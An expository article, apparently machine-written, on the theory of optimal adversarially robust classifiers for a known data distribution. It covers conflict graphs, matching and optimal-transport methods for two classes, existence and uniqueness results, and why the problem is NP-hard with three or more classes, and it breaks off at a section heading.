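# The optimal robust classifier for a known data distribution: how to compute it, and why that is NP-hard in general

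## The problem: the best classifier under attack when the distribution is known

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or label a scan of handwriting with a digit from 0 to 9. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary inputs, but someone can often make them mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, mention a picture of a dog that a network could take for a hand-blower. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and they have worked for more than a decade on training methods that resist them.

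*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites accuracies of 71% under attack and over 99% without an attacker on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some of that gap may come from imperfect training, and some may be unavoidable because inputs with different labels lie too close together for any rule to protect them all.

One way to separate these causes is to suppose we know exactly how inputs and labels are distributed, and ask how well the best possible classifier would do against an attacker. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) came to this question in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* after training on attacked images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training stopped making progress once the attacker could change each pixel by more than about 0.35 on a scale from 0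 to 1, and they wanted to know whether the training was at fault or the task was impossible. As part of their answer, they proved that finding the best classifier under attack is NP-hard in general, which means, roughly, that nobody expects a fast exact method to exist.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Let x stand for an input, written as a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities, and y for a label from a finite set. The joint distribution D gives the probability D(x, y) of each pair of input and label. One input may have several possible labels, as when a scrawl is a 4 in some people's handwriting and a 9 in others'. The error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a random pair:

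R(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y )

Its accuracy is 1 − R(h). When D is a list of separate points, the accuracy is a sum with one term for each input:

accuracy of h = Σₓ D(x, h(x))

The term for x depends on the label that h gives to x and on nothing else, so each term can be made as large as possible on its own. The result is the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier when there is no attacker:

h*(x) = the label y for which D(x, y) is largest

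With two labels, +1 and −1, the rule is to answer +1 wherever the probability of +1 given x is at least one half.

Now let an attacker move each input a little before the classifier sees it. The perturbation ball of x contains every input within a distance ε, the perturbation size:

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The subscript p determines how to measure distance. For p = 2, this is the straight-line distance. For p = ∞, it is the largest change in any coordinate. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, may therefore shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ0 attacker may change a limited number of coordinates by any amount.

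A labelled point (x, y) is robustly correct when the classifier gives the label y to every input in B(x). Robust accuracy is the probability that a random labelled point is robustly correct, and robust error is the probability that it is not:

robust accuracy of h = Pr( h(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x) )

robust error of h = Pr( h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) )

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. For larger ε, it is never higher than ordinary accuracy, because the ball around x contains x itself. An optimal robust classifier has the highest robust accuracy of any classifier, and that value is the accuracy ceiling for the given distribution, norm and ε. The ceiling is taken over every function from inputs to labels, whether or not a neural network could represent it, so it applies to every deterministic network.

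The ceiling separates the error caused by the attack from the error caused by limited data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) splits the gap between a classifier's robust error and the Bayes classifier's ordinary error into two parts. The first is the gap between the classifier's robust error and that of the optimal robust classifier, and more data can shrink it. The second is the gap between the optimal robust classifier's robust error and the Bayes classifier's ordinary error, and it remains even when D is fully known. For a broad family of smooth two-class distributions, the paper proves how fast the second part grows with ε in the worst case. It grows either as a fractional power of ε, which is steep for small ε, or roughly in proportion to ε, depending on how smooth the distribution is and how much probability lies near the boundary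 between the classes.

### Two points that cannot both be safe

Shaeiri and colleagues give a minimal example in which the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier differ. The distribution has two points, x₁ with label 1 and x₂ with label −1, each with probability 1/2, and the distance between them is at most ε. The Bayes classifier labels both points correctly when there is no attacker, but it is always wrong under attack because the attacker can move each point onto the other. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attacker. No classifier does better under attack, because to be robustly correct on both points it would have to give x₂ both labels.

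The same thing can happen when the inputs are spread over an interval. In an example adapted from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of label +1 is a sine wave that ranges from 0 to 1 and repeats every ε/2. The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label at each input and has an ordinary accuracy of about 82%. But every input is within ε of some inputs it labels +1 and others it labels −1, so its robust accuracy is 0. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust accuracy of 1/2.

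For the Bayes classifier, the sum for accuracy could be maximised by choosing the label of each input independently. The corresponding sum for robust accuracy has one term for each labelled point, and the term for (x, y) counts only if h gives the label y throughout B(x). If the label of one input z changes from A to B, every A-labelled point within ε of z can no longer be robustly correct. A B-labelled point within ε of z becomes robustly correct only if the rest of its ball already has the label B, which depends on the labels of inputs up to 2ε away from z. Those labels affect further points in turn. The best label at z therefore depends on labels elsewhere, and Awasthi and colleagues conclude that one has to reason about the pattern of labels over the whole input space. When *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban and colleagues, 2020) was published, researchers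 had found no counterpart to the one-input-at-a-time method for robust error.

### The conflict graph

For a distribution on finitely many points, the problem has an exact and fairly simple description. It rests on the fact that a classifier can be robustly correct on two points with different labels exactly when their perturbation balls do not overlap.

If the balls of (x, A) and (x′, B) share an input z, a classifier that gives each input one label cannot be robustly correct on both points, because it would have to label z both A and B. If the balls are disjoint, a classifier can be robustly correct on both points by answering A throughout the first ball and B throughout the second.

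Whether two balls overlap is a matter of distance. If some z lies within ε of both x and x′, then x and x′ are at most 2ε apart, by the triangle inequality. If they are at most 2ε apart, the midpoint between them lies within ε of each. So the balls are disjoint exactly when the distance is greater than 2ε. The two-point example above, with its distance of at most ε, is therefore more extreme than it needs to be. At any distance up to 2ε the attacker can bring both points to the same place, and the ceiling is still 1/2. (The midpoint has to be an input that the attacker may use. Where inputs are strings of bits, for instance, it may not exist, and then the overlap of the balls is the criterion and not the distance.)

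The conflict graph records these clashes. Its vertices are the labelled points with positive probability, and an edge joins two points with different labels whose balls overlap. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) used such a graph for two classes, and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any number of classes. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and its weight is the total probability of its points.

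The points on which a classifier is robustly correct always form an independent set, since an edge inside the set would be a pair that cannot both be robustly correct. No deterministic classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy above the weight of the heaviest independent set. This bound is also attainable. Take any independent set S and define a classifier as follows: if z lies within ε of a point of S, give z that point's label, and otherwise give z any label at all. The instruction never calls for two labels at once, because two points of S with different labels and a common z in their balls would be joined by an edge. Every point of S is then robustly correct. Hence, as Dai and colleagues state it for deterministic classifiers:

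accuracy ceiling = the largest total probability of any independent set S in the conflict graph

An even simpler classifier that does the same job gives z the label of the nearest point in S. If z lies within ε of a point x in S, every point of S with a different label is farther from z than x is, because otherwise that point and x would be at most 2ε apart and in conflict. Once S is known, labelling a new input only requires comparing distances, so all the difficulty is in finding the heaviest S.

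The Bayes classifier is the special case ε = 0, where the only conflicts are between different labels at the same input, and the heaviest independent set keeps the most likely label at each input. For any ε, the complement of an independent set is a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge, so the lowest possible robust error is the weight of the lightest vertex cover.

The lowest robust error can jump when the data barely change, and anyone estimating it from samples has to allow for that. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely points at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with a different label. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and ε = 1. Each pair of points is exactly 2ε apart, and the balls of radius ε around all three contain the origin. The attacker can therefore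 move every point there, and the lowest robust error is 2/3. If the third point moves left by any amount, however small, its ball no longer touches the other two, and the lowest robust error drops to 1/3.

### A pentagon

Suppose five equally likely points lie at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of length 1, labelled A, B, A, B, C in order, and the attacker can move a point by up to ε = 0.6 in straight-line distance. Two points conflict if they have different labels and are at most 2ε = 1.2 apart, so that the balls of radius ε around them meet. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart and have different labels, so they conflict. Corners that are not neighbours are about 1.62 apart, so they do not. The conflict graph is therefore a ring of five points and five edges.

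At most one end of each edge can be robustly correct, so the five edges have at most five such ends. Each corner is an end of two edges, so at most 2.5 corners can be robustly correct. A deterministic classifier is robustly correct on a whole number of corners, so it can get at most 2. It can achieve this with any two corners that are not neighbours, so its best robust accuracy is 2 in 5, or 40%, although the Bayes classifier labels all five points correctly without an attacker.

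There are five such pairs of corners, and each gives an optimal robust classifier. Keeping the two A corners gives a classifier that answers A everywhere, while keeping the first and fourth corners gives one that answers A near the first and B near the fourth. These two classifiers are very different but do equally well under attack. A classifier that may answer at random does better on the pentagon, and the half corner left over in the count above suggests why.

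In this example, no balls overlap while ε is below 0.5, so some classifier is robustly correct on all five points. At 0.5, neighbouring balls touch and the ceiling falls to 40%. It falls no further as ε grows, because a classifier that answers A everywhere is right on two of the five points. For any distribution, the ceiling is at least the probability of the most common label.

### Continuous distributions

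Real inputs such as photographs vary continuously, and a list of points is at best a sample of them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, worked out the continuous version, which they call the r-optimal classifier, with r in place of ε. Instead of choosing which points to keep, one chooses a region S₁, …, S_C of the input space for each of the C labels. The regions must be at least 2r apart from each other, and the aim is to make this total as large as possible:

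Σⱼ Pr( x lies in Sⱼ and y = j )

The classifier then answers j at every input within r of Sⱼ.

The proof that this is the best possible has the same two directions as before. For any classifier, let Sⱼ be the set of inputs around which it answers j out to a distance r. On a straight line from a point of Sᵢ to a point of Sⱼ, where i ≠ j, the classifier answers i along the first stretch of length r and j along the last. These stretches cannot overlap, so the line is at least 2r long. Every classifier thus gives a permitted choice of regions, and its robust accuracy is the total above. Conversely, the best choice of regions gives a classifier that attains that total. When r = 0, the distance requirement disappears and the optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier.

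The wording "at least 2r" differs slightly from the finite case, where points exactly 2ε apart already conflicted. Yang and colleagues count a point as robust even if the label changes at a distance of exactly r, while the perturbation ball defined above includes its edge. On finite lists with exact ties, as in Kim and Kwon's example, the two conventions can give different ceilings. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid the issue in their easiest case by requiring the two classes to lie strictly more than 2r apart, which makes the ceiling 1.

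Yang and colleagues also turned the definition into a training method. They delete the fewest training points needed to leave points with different labels far enough apart, then train an ordinary method, such as nearest neighbours, on the rest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that, for nearest neighbours and some related methods, the resulting classifier approaches the r-optimal classifier as the sample grows.

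A finite list of inputs always has an optimal robust classifier, since there are finitely many independent sets to compare. For continuous distributions, existence needs proof, and Awasthi and colleagues gave general conditions under which an optimal robust classifier exists when there are two classes. The optimal classifier need not be unique. In an example from Frank, inputs lie on a line between −1 and 1. Those within 1/4 of zero, with a total probability of 0.1, have one label, and the rest have the other. With ε = 1/8, answering the common label everywhere is optimal and has a robust error of 0.1. A classifier that switches to the rare label within 1/8 of zero has the same robust error, because no input of the common class lies close enough to be affected, but its ordinary error is 0.05 instead of 0.1. Optimal robust classifiers can thus differ in ordinary accuracy, so the choice among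 them matters.

### When the move changes the true label

Robust error, as defined so far, holds the label y fixed while the attacker moves x. That is questionable if the attacker can turn a picture of a 4 into something that everyone would call a 9. A classifier that then answers 9 has made no mistake in any ordinary sense, but the definition counts one. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a different definition for this reason. It needs a reference classifier g that supplies the true label everywhere, such as human judgement. A move from x to x′ within distance ε then counts against h only if

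h(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and h(x′) ≠ g(x)

so that a move which changes the true label does not count.

Under this definition the problem largely disappears. If g is the Bayes classifier, it has no adversarial error, and Suggala and colleagues prove that any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial error is itself a Bayes classifier. On the pentagon, if the true label of every input is the label of the nearest corner, the classifier that follows this rule has no adversarial error, so the 40% ceiling no longer applies.

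Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set a closely related pair of definitions side by side. With c for the true labelling, they are:

constant in the ball: Pr( h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x) )

exact in the ball: Pr( h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(x) )

The first definition, which keeps the label fixed, works badly for parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping one chosen bit always changes the true label, so even the true labelling has a robust error of 1 against an attacker who may flip a single bit. The second definition compares the classifier's output with the true label of the altered input. It is hard to evaluate in practice because it requires the true labels of inputs that never occur in the data. Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer it, because an attacker's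 power should come from making the classifier differ from the truth.

When the known distribution is given as a list, it makes sense to keep the fixed-label definition because the list contains no true labels for the inputs between its points. But under this definition, a low ceiling can mean either that the classes are intrinsically hard to protect or that ε is so large that the attacker can reach inputs that really belong to another class.

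The definitions agree when ε is small enough. Suggala and colleagues show that if the Bayes classifier's prediction never changes within ε of any input that can occur, minimising ordinary error together with fixed-label adversarial error still gives a Bayes classifier. They tested this on inputs spread over two squares whose facing sides are 2 apart, with 30% of the labels in each square flipped at random. The trained classifiers' ordinary error stayed at 0.3, the lowest possible, for every ε up to 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, but could rise for larger ε.

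### What it means for the problem to be NP-hard

The hardness theorem concerns the fixed-label definition. In the finite case, the input is an explicit list of n labelled points with their coordinates and probabilities, together with ε and the norm. The output is an optimal robust classifier or, equivalently, the heaviest independent set in the conflict graph. The problem involves no estimation from samples and no neural network training.

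Finding the Bayes classifier from such a list takes a single pass through it. For the optimal robust classifier, the obvious method is to try every subset of the points and keep the heaviest one without conflicts. That is quick for the pentagon, which has 32 subsets. But a list of 300 points has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, which is too many to try, so a better method would have to avoid this search.

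Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed proof of "yes". One such problem is whether some classifier reaches a robust accuracy of at least 40% on a given list. The proposed proof is a set of points, and one checks it by adding up their probabilities and testing each pair for a conflict. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. These include thousands of scheduling, routing and packing tasks for which nobody has found a fast method. Most experts believe that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

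NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many particular lists may still be easy. Shaeiri and colleagues go on to study distributions, such as two Gaussian clouds, whose optimal robust classifier has a simple formula. They also stress that this hardness differs from the familiar difficulty of training a network whose error has many local minima. With unlimited data, one could avoid that difficulty in ordinary classification by estimating D closely and computing the Bayes classifier from the estimate, but the robust problem would still be hard.

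How hard the problem is for a given list of points depends first on the number of labels. Yang and colleagues note that with three or more labels, finding the best set of points to keep is NP-hard. With two labels, every edge of the conflict graph connects one class to the other, so a matching algorithm finds the heaviest independent set quickly.

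## Two classes: computing the best accuracy by matching

The two-class conflict graph is bipartite, meaning that all its edges run between two groups, here the + points and the − points. Fast algorithms can find the smallest vertex cover of a bipartite graph.

The method uses a matching, which is a set of edges that share no points. Suppose that all n points are equally likely, so that the lowest robust error is the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by n. If a matching has k edges, every cover has at least k points, since a cover must include an end of each edge and no two of these edges share a point. In some graphs the smallest cover is larger than the largest matching. In a pentagon, for example, the largest matching has two edges but the smallest cover has three points. In a bipartite graph the two sizes are always equal, by the König–Egerváry theorem. Rings of odd length, like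 the pentagon, cannot occur in a bipartite graph, because the labels alternate along any path.

### The algorithm

1. Compute the distance from every + point to every − point. Distances within a class do not matter.
2. Draw an edge wherever the distance is at most 2ε.
3. Find a largest matching. Begin with no edges and look for a path from an unmatched + point to an unmatched − point that alternates between edges outside the matching and edges inside it. Swapping the two along the path gives a matching with one more edge. When no such path remains, the matching is as large as possible.
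4. Read off the cover. From each unmatched + point, walk along any edge to a − point, then back along that point's matched edge to another + point, and continue until there is nowhere new to go. The cover consists of the + points that the walk did not reach and the − points that it did.
5. Delete the cover, and give every input the label of the nearest remaining point.

Step 4 also proves the theorem. The cover touches every edge. If an edge's + end is on the walk, the walk also reaches its − end, which is in the cover. If its + end is off the walk, that + end is in the cover. Each point in the cover also belongs to a different matched edge. The + points off the walk are all matched, because the walk started from every unmatched + point. The − points on the walk are matched, because otherwise step 3 would have found a longer matching. No matched edge has both ends in the cover, because the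 walk always continues from a − point to its partner. The cover is therefore no larger than the matching, and it cannot be smaller.

Yang and colleagues use the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for step 3. It looks for many alternating paths at once and takes time proportional to m√n for a graph with n points and m edges. For the list of 300 points that was too long to search subset by subset, the graph has at most 22,500 edges if each label has half the points, so m√n is below 400,000. The graph often has few edges, because most points of different classes lie far apart when ε is small. If m grows only in proportion to n, the matching takes time of order n^1.5, and computing the distances becomes the slower step. For very large lists, Yang and colleagues mention approximate matching algorithms that run in linear time.

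### Six points on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, six points are equally likely, and ε = 0.6. The label is + at 0, 3 and 4, and − at 1, 3.5 and 8. Since 2ε = 1.2, the edges join 0 to 1, 3 to 3.5, and 4 to 3.5. The point at 8 has no edges.

The largest matching has two edges, because the last two edges share the point at 3.5. One such matching pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 3.5, which leaves 4 as the only unmatched + point. The walk starts at 4, goes to 3.5, and follows the matched edge back to 3, where it ends. The cover consists of 0, the + point that the walk did not reach, and 3.5, the − point that it did. Removing the cover leaves four of the six points, so the accuracy ceiling is 4/6. The nearest-point rule on these four points predicts − below 2, + between 2 and 6, and − above 6.

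Starting the walk from the unmatched − point instead gives a different cover, 1 and 3.5, which leaves the points 0, 3, 4 and 8. The resulting classifier predicts + below 6 and − above it. It has the same robust accuracy but switches labels once instead of twice.

Even the first solution does not fully determine the classifier. To be robustly correct on the − point at 1, a classifier must answer − from 0.4 to 1.6, but it can give either answer below 0.4. Answering + there raises its ordinary accuracy from 4/6 to 5/6, because it then gets the point at 0 right when there is no attacker. Its robust accuracy does not change, since the attacker can still move that point to 0.5.

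### Points with different probabilities

If the points are not equally likely, the task is to find the vertex cover with the smallest total probability, and a maximum flow replaces the matching. The flow runs from a source to the + points, along the edges to the − points, and from there to a sink. Each point can carry flow up to its probability, and the edges have no limit. Blocking a set of points stops all flow exactly when the set touches every edge, which makes it a vertex cover. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the total probability of the lightest cover, and standard algorithms find both quickly.

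For the same six points, let the + points at 0, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.15, and let the − points at 1, 3.5 and 8 have probabilities 0.2, 0.35 and 0.1. All the + points can now send their full probability across, because 3.5 has room for both 3 and 4. The maximum flow is 0.35, the lightest cover consists of the three + points, and the optimal robust classifier answers − everywhere, with a robust accuracy of 0.65. With the earlier probabilities, the best choice was to give up the point at 3.5 to save its two neighbours, but now that point has more probability than both of them together (0.35 against 0.25).

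### The same result as a transport problem

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a theorem that extends the matching argument to continuous distributions. Let the two classes be equally likely, and let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the inputs within each class. Then

C(P₊, P₋) = 1 − 2 × (lowest robust error)

where C is an optimal transport cost, the lowest cost of rearranging one distribution into another. A plan for the rearrangement is called a coupling. It is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own follows P₊ and x′ on its own follows P₋. For two lists of equally likely points of the same length, it is enough to consider plans that pair each + point with one − point. The cost of a pair is

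c(x, x′) = 0 if B(x) and B(x′) overlap, and 1 if they are disjoint

and the cost of a coupling is its average over all pairs, which is the probability that a random pair has disjoint balls. C is the lowest value that any coupling can reach. In most transport problems the cost grows with distance, but here it only records whether the attacker can make the two points look the same.

In the six-point example with equal probabilities, pairing 0 with 1, 3 with 3.5, and 4 with 8 leaves only the last pair with disjoint balls. So C = 1/3, and the lowest robust error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, the same value the matching gave. At ε = 0, C is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and the theorem becomes the classical formula for the error of the Bayes classifier. When C = 0, no classifier does better than a coin toss. Pydi (2022) showed in *Adversarial Robustness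 in Machine Learning* that this happens exactly when some coupling moves no probability further than 2ε.

Half of the proof is short. For any classifier, let r(x) be 1 if it is robustly correct on x and 0 if not. A classifier cannot be robustly correct on both members of a pair whose balls overlap, so for every pair

r(x) + r(x′) ≤ 1 + c(x, x′)

When we average over a coupling, the left side becomes twice the robust accuracy and the right side becomes 1 plus the cost of the coupling, so no classifier can have a robust error below (1 − C)/2.

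Bhagoji and colleagues prove the other half by building a classifier that achieves this bound, using the walk from step 4 in a continuous setting. Given a minimum-cost coupling, the walk starts from the + inputs paired at cost 1, goes to every − input that conflicts with one of them, then to the + inputs paired with those, and so on. It never reaches a − input paired at cost 1, because re-pairing along the route would then give a coupling with lower cost. The classifier protects the + inputs that the walk reaches and the − inputs that it does not. It is robustly correct on both members of every pair of cost 1 and on exactly one member of every other pair, so the inequality above becomes an equality.

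Pydi's thesis, which covers work with his adviser Varun Jog, has a shorter proof based on Strassen's theorem. That theorem expresses the same cost as a choice of which inputs to protect:

C = the largest value of P₊(A) − P₋(A²ᵋ), over all sets A

Here A²ᵋ contains every input within 2ε of A. Protecting the + inputs in A means giving up every − input that conflicts with them, so the formula maximizes the share of + inputs protected minus the share of − inputs given up. On the six points, A = {3, 4} gives 2/3 − 1/3 and A = {0, 3, 4} gives 1 − 2/3. Both equal 1/3, and the two sets correspond to the two classifiers found above.

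Pydi also extended the theorem to classes that are not equally likely. The coupling must then include all of the rarer class, but part of the more common class may stay unpaired. The lowest robust error is the probability of the rarer class times the largest share of it that a coupling can pair with conflicting points. In the example with unequal probabilities, all of the + class can be paired with conflicting points, so the error is its full probability, 0.35.

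### An optimal pairing is also an optimal attack

The pairs of cost 0 give an attack that does not depend on the classifier. The balls of the two points in such a pair share an input, and the attacker moves both points there. For the six points, the attacker can send 0 and 1 to 0.5, send 3 and 3.5 to 3.25, and leave 4 and 8 in place. Whatever label a classifier gives 0.5, it is wrong about one of two equally likely points, and the same holds at 3.25. Every classifier therefore has an error of at least 2/6 on the altered points, which equals the lowest robust error.

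Pydi proves that the game between classifier and attacker therefore has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a fixed classifier and a fixed attack such that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The lowest robust error is then the ordinary Bayes error on the worst pair of distributions that the attacker can produce. The pentagon, which has three labels, has no such equilibrium because its largest matching is smaller than its smallest cover.

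Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, reached the transport formula by a related route that emphasised the attacker's side. Dohmatob describes the results as an extension of those of Bhagoji and colleagues, while Pydi and Jog reached their version separately. Dohmatob allows any rule about which input may replace which, and proves that (1 − C)/2 is still a lower bound on the error when a pair has zero transport cost if one member may replace the other. That bound can be too low, because two points may both be able to reach a third input without being able to reach each other. For attacks limited by distance, Dohmatob makes the bound exact by assuming that any two inputs have a midpoint, and shows that C is the smallest total variation distance between the classes that an attacker can create by moving both. Dohmatob's ε is the distance at which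 two points conflict, so it corresponds to 2ε here. The algorithm for lists of points is again a bipartite matching, adapted from a 2015 paper on statistical testing by Harel and Mannor.

Dohmatob concludes that practitioners should train in the ordinary way on attacked data, but this can fail on the six points. A classifier that answers − at 3.25 and + at 4 is as accurate as any other on the altered points, but it is not robustly correct at 3, whose ball contains 3.25, or at 3.5, whose ball contains 4. Its robust accuracy is at most 3/6, which is below the ceiling. This happens because the attack created ties. Breaking a tie either way gives the same accuracy on the altered data, but not always against an attacker who responds to the classifier. With the unequal probabilities, the attacker can move 0 and 1 to 0.5, and 3 and 4 to 3.5. The − label is then strictly more likely at every altered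 point, and ordinary training on these data would give the right answers there.

The calculation is exact for a list of points, but the list is often a sample from a continuous distribution. The best robust accuracy computed from a sample is, on average, higher than the true value for the distribution, because the best classifier for the sample can fit its chance patterns. Dohmatob cites Harel and Mannor's result that the number of points needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

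### Does an optimal classifier always exist?

For a continuous distribution there are infinitely many classifiers, and perhaps none of them reaches the greatest lower bound of their robust errors, just as 1/x² gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never equals it. For ordinary error, the Bayes classifier always reaches the bound. For robust error, one can take a sequence of classifiers whose errors approach the bound, but their + and − regions might form ever finer stripes that do not converge to any region.

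There is also a more technical problem with the expanded region Aᵋ, the set of inputs within ε of A. The robust error of a classifier with + region A depends on the probability of Aᵋ, but Pydi proves that Aᵋ can fall outside the Borel sets, the standard family of sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities, even when A is a Borel set. Pydi also reports that neglecting such details has led to incorrect proofs. Both Pydi and Awasthi and colleagues solve this by working with a larger family of sets.

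The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues also shows that an optimal robust classifier exists. It assumes equally likely classes, a complete and separable input space (such as ordinary d-dimensional space), and perturbation sets that are closed, nonempty, and do not suddenly expand as the input moves slightly. Awasthi and colleagues instead assume that at least one class has a density, so that it puts no probability on sets of zero volume. Under this assumption, they allow any norm and any class probabilities.

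Their proof uses the attack to remove the stripes, since the expanded region Aᵋ is solid if the stripes are much thinner than ε. More generally, any sequence of regions has a subsequence whose expanded regions converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume, which has zero probability under the class that has a density. If the robust errors of the sequence approach the minimum, the limit of the subsequence is an optimal classifier. They also show that some optimal classifier has a + region that is a union of balls of radius ε, with no spikes or slivers too thin to hold one. A thinner part cannot contain the ball around any + point, so removing it never raises the robust error.

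The 2021 version of that paper omitted the density assumption and contained two errors in its theorem statements, which the extended version corrects. The paper leaves open whether an optimum exists when the attacker rotates the input or rescales each coordinate. Frank treats existence as settled for the usual attacks with two labels, as do Kim and Kwon.

### Finding every optimum when inputs lie on a line

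In one dimension, Frank gives a procedure for finding all the optimal classifiers when both classes have continuous densities. Let p₊ and p₋ be the densities, each multiplied by the probability of its class, and suppose that a + interval ends at b with a − interval to its right. Moving b slightly to the right saves + points near b − ε and loses − points near b + ε. At an optimum the gain and the loss must balance:

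p₊(b − ε) = p₋(b + ε)

The left end of a + interval satisfies the mirror image of this equation. At ε = 0, the equation is the usual condition for the boundary of the Bayes classifier, where the two labels are equally likely.

The procedure finds all the solutions, forms every arrangement of + and − intervals that are longer than 2ε and end at these solutions, and keeps the arrangements with the lowest robust error. It can skip shorter intervals because Frank proves that any optimal classifier on a line has an equally good version without them.

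For example, let p₊(x) = (1 − x)/3 and p₋(x) = (1 + x)/6 for x between −1 and 1. The Bayes classifier switches from + to − at 1/3. Under an attack of size ε, the equation gives b = (1 + ε)/3, so the boundary moves right, which favours the more common label, +. The robust error of this classifier is 2(1 + ε)²/9. Always answering + has a robust error of 1/3, which is lower than any boundary can achieve once ε exceeds √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22.

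### When is the optimum unique?

Optimal classifiers that differ only where their answers do not affect robust accuracy should not count as separate optima. Frank calls two optimal classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier that agrees with both of them wherever they agree is also optimal. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent. In the example with densities (1 − x)/3 and (1 + x)/6, the optimum is unique except at ε = √1.5 − 1, where the threshold and the constant classifier tie.

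Uniqueness can also fail at every ε > 0. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is + with probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes classifier is unique and switches at 0. For ε up to 1/3, a switch at any point between −ε and ε is optimal, with robust error 1/4 + 3ε/4, because moving the switch within this range gains as many robustly correct points of one label as it loses of the other. The ordinary errors of these classifiers range from 1/4 to 1/4 + ε/4, and the switch at 0 has the lowest, so it gives optimal robustness without any loss of ordinary accuracy.

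Frank's criterion for uniqueness depends on ties, inputs where both labels are equally likely, which also appeared in the attack on the six points. When the inputs have a density, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no probability on ties. In the evenly spread example, no input is close to a tie before the attack, but every optimal attack puts some probability on ties, so the optimum is not unique in this sense.

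Uniqueness matters for training because networks learn by minimising a smooth substitute for the error, such as cross-entropy, on attacked inputs. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for distributions with a density and a convex substitute loss, driving the loss to its minimum is certain to drive the robust error to its minimum if and only if the optimum is unique up to degeneracy. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same condition to bound how far the robust error can be above its minimum when the loss is only close to its own. Changing the loss does not by itself make the minimiser unique. Even cross-entropy, which is strictly convex, puts no penalty on a classifier's answers at inputs more than ε from all the data, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification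 with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that, in any number of dimensions, all optimal robust classifiers are close to the Bayes classifier, and therefore to one another, when ε is small. This requires the Bayes classifier to be unique in a stable way and to have a sufficiently regular boundary. If that boundary is smooth, the distance to the Bayes classifier shrinks at least in proportion to ε. Frank's detailed description of which optimal classifiers are equivalent covers only inputs on a line, and extending it to higher dimensions remains an open problem.

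## Three or more classes: why the problem is NP-hard

With two labels, the conflict graph has no rings of odd length, so a matching is enough to find the optimal robust classifier. A third label makes odd rings possible. Three points with different labels can all conflict with one another, and in the pentagon a single point labelled C was enough to complete the ring of five.

Finding a heaviest independent set is NP-hard in general graphs, as Dai and colleagues point out, but this does not prove that the classification problem is hard. Conflict graphs might all be of some special kind on which the search is quick, as they are with two labels. A hardness proof must instead start from any graph in a family on which independent sets are hard to find, and place labelled points in space so that an optimal robust classifier for them reveals the graph's largest independent set. If the points can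 be placed quickly, a fast method for finding classifiers would also give a fast method for finding independent sets. Such a translation is called a reduction.

Finding a largest independent set is NP-hard because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into one of this kind. In 3-SAT, we are given m clauses, each containing three conditions of the form "x is true" or "x is false", and must decide whether some assignment of true and false meets at least one condition in every clause. We draw a triangle for each clause, with one vertex for each condition, and add an edge between any two vertices whose conditions contradict each other. An independent set has at most one vertex in each triangle, so it has at most m vertices. If it has exactly m, it contains one condition from every clause and no two of them contradict each other, so some assignment meets them all. Conversely, if an assignment satisfies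 every clause, picking one condition it meets from each triangle gives an independent set of size m. A fast method for finding largest independent sets would therefore solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

### The 2020 proof

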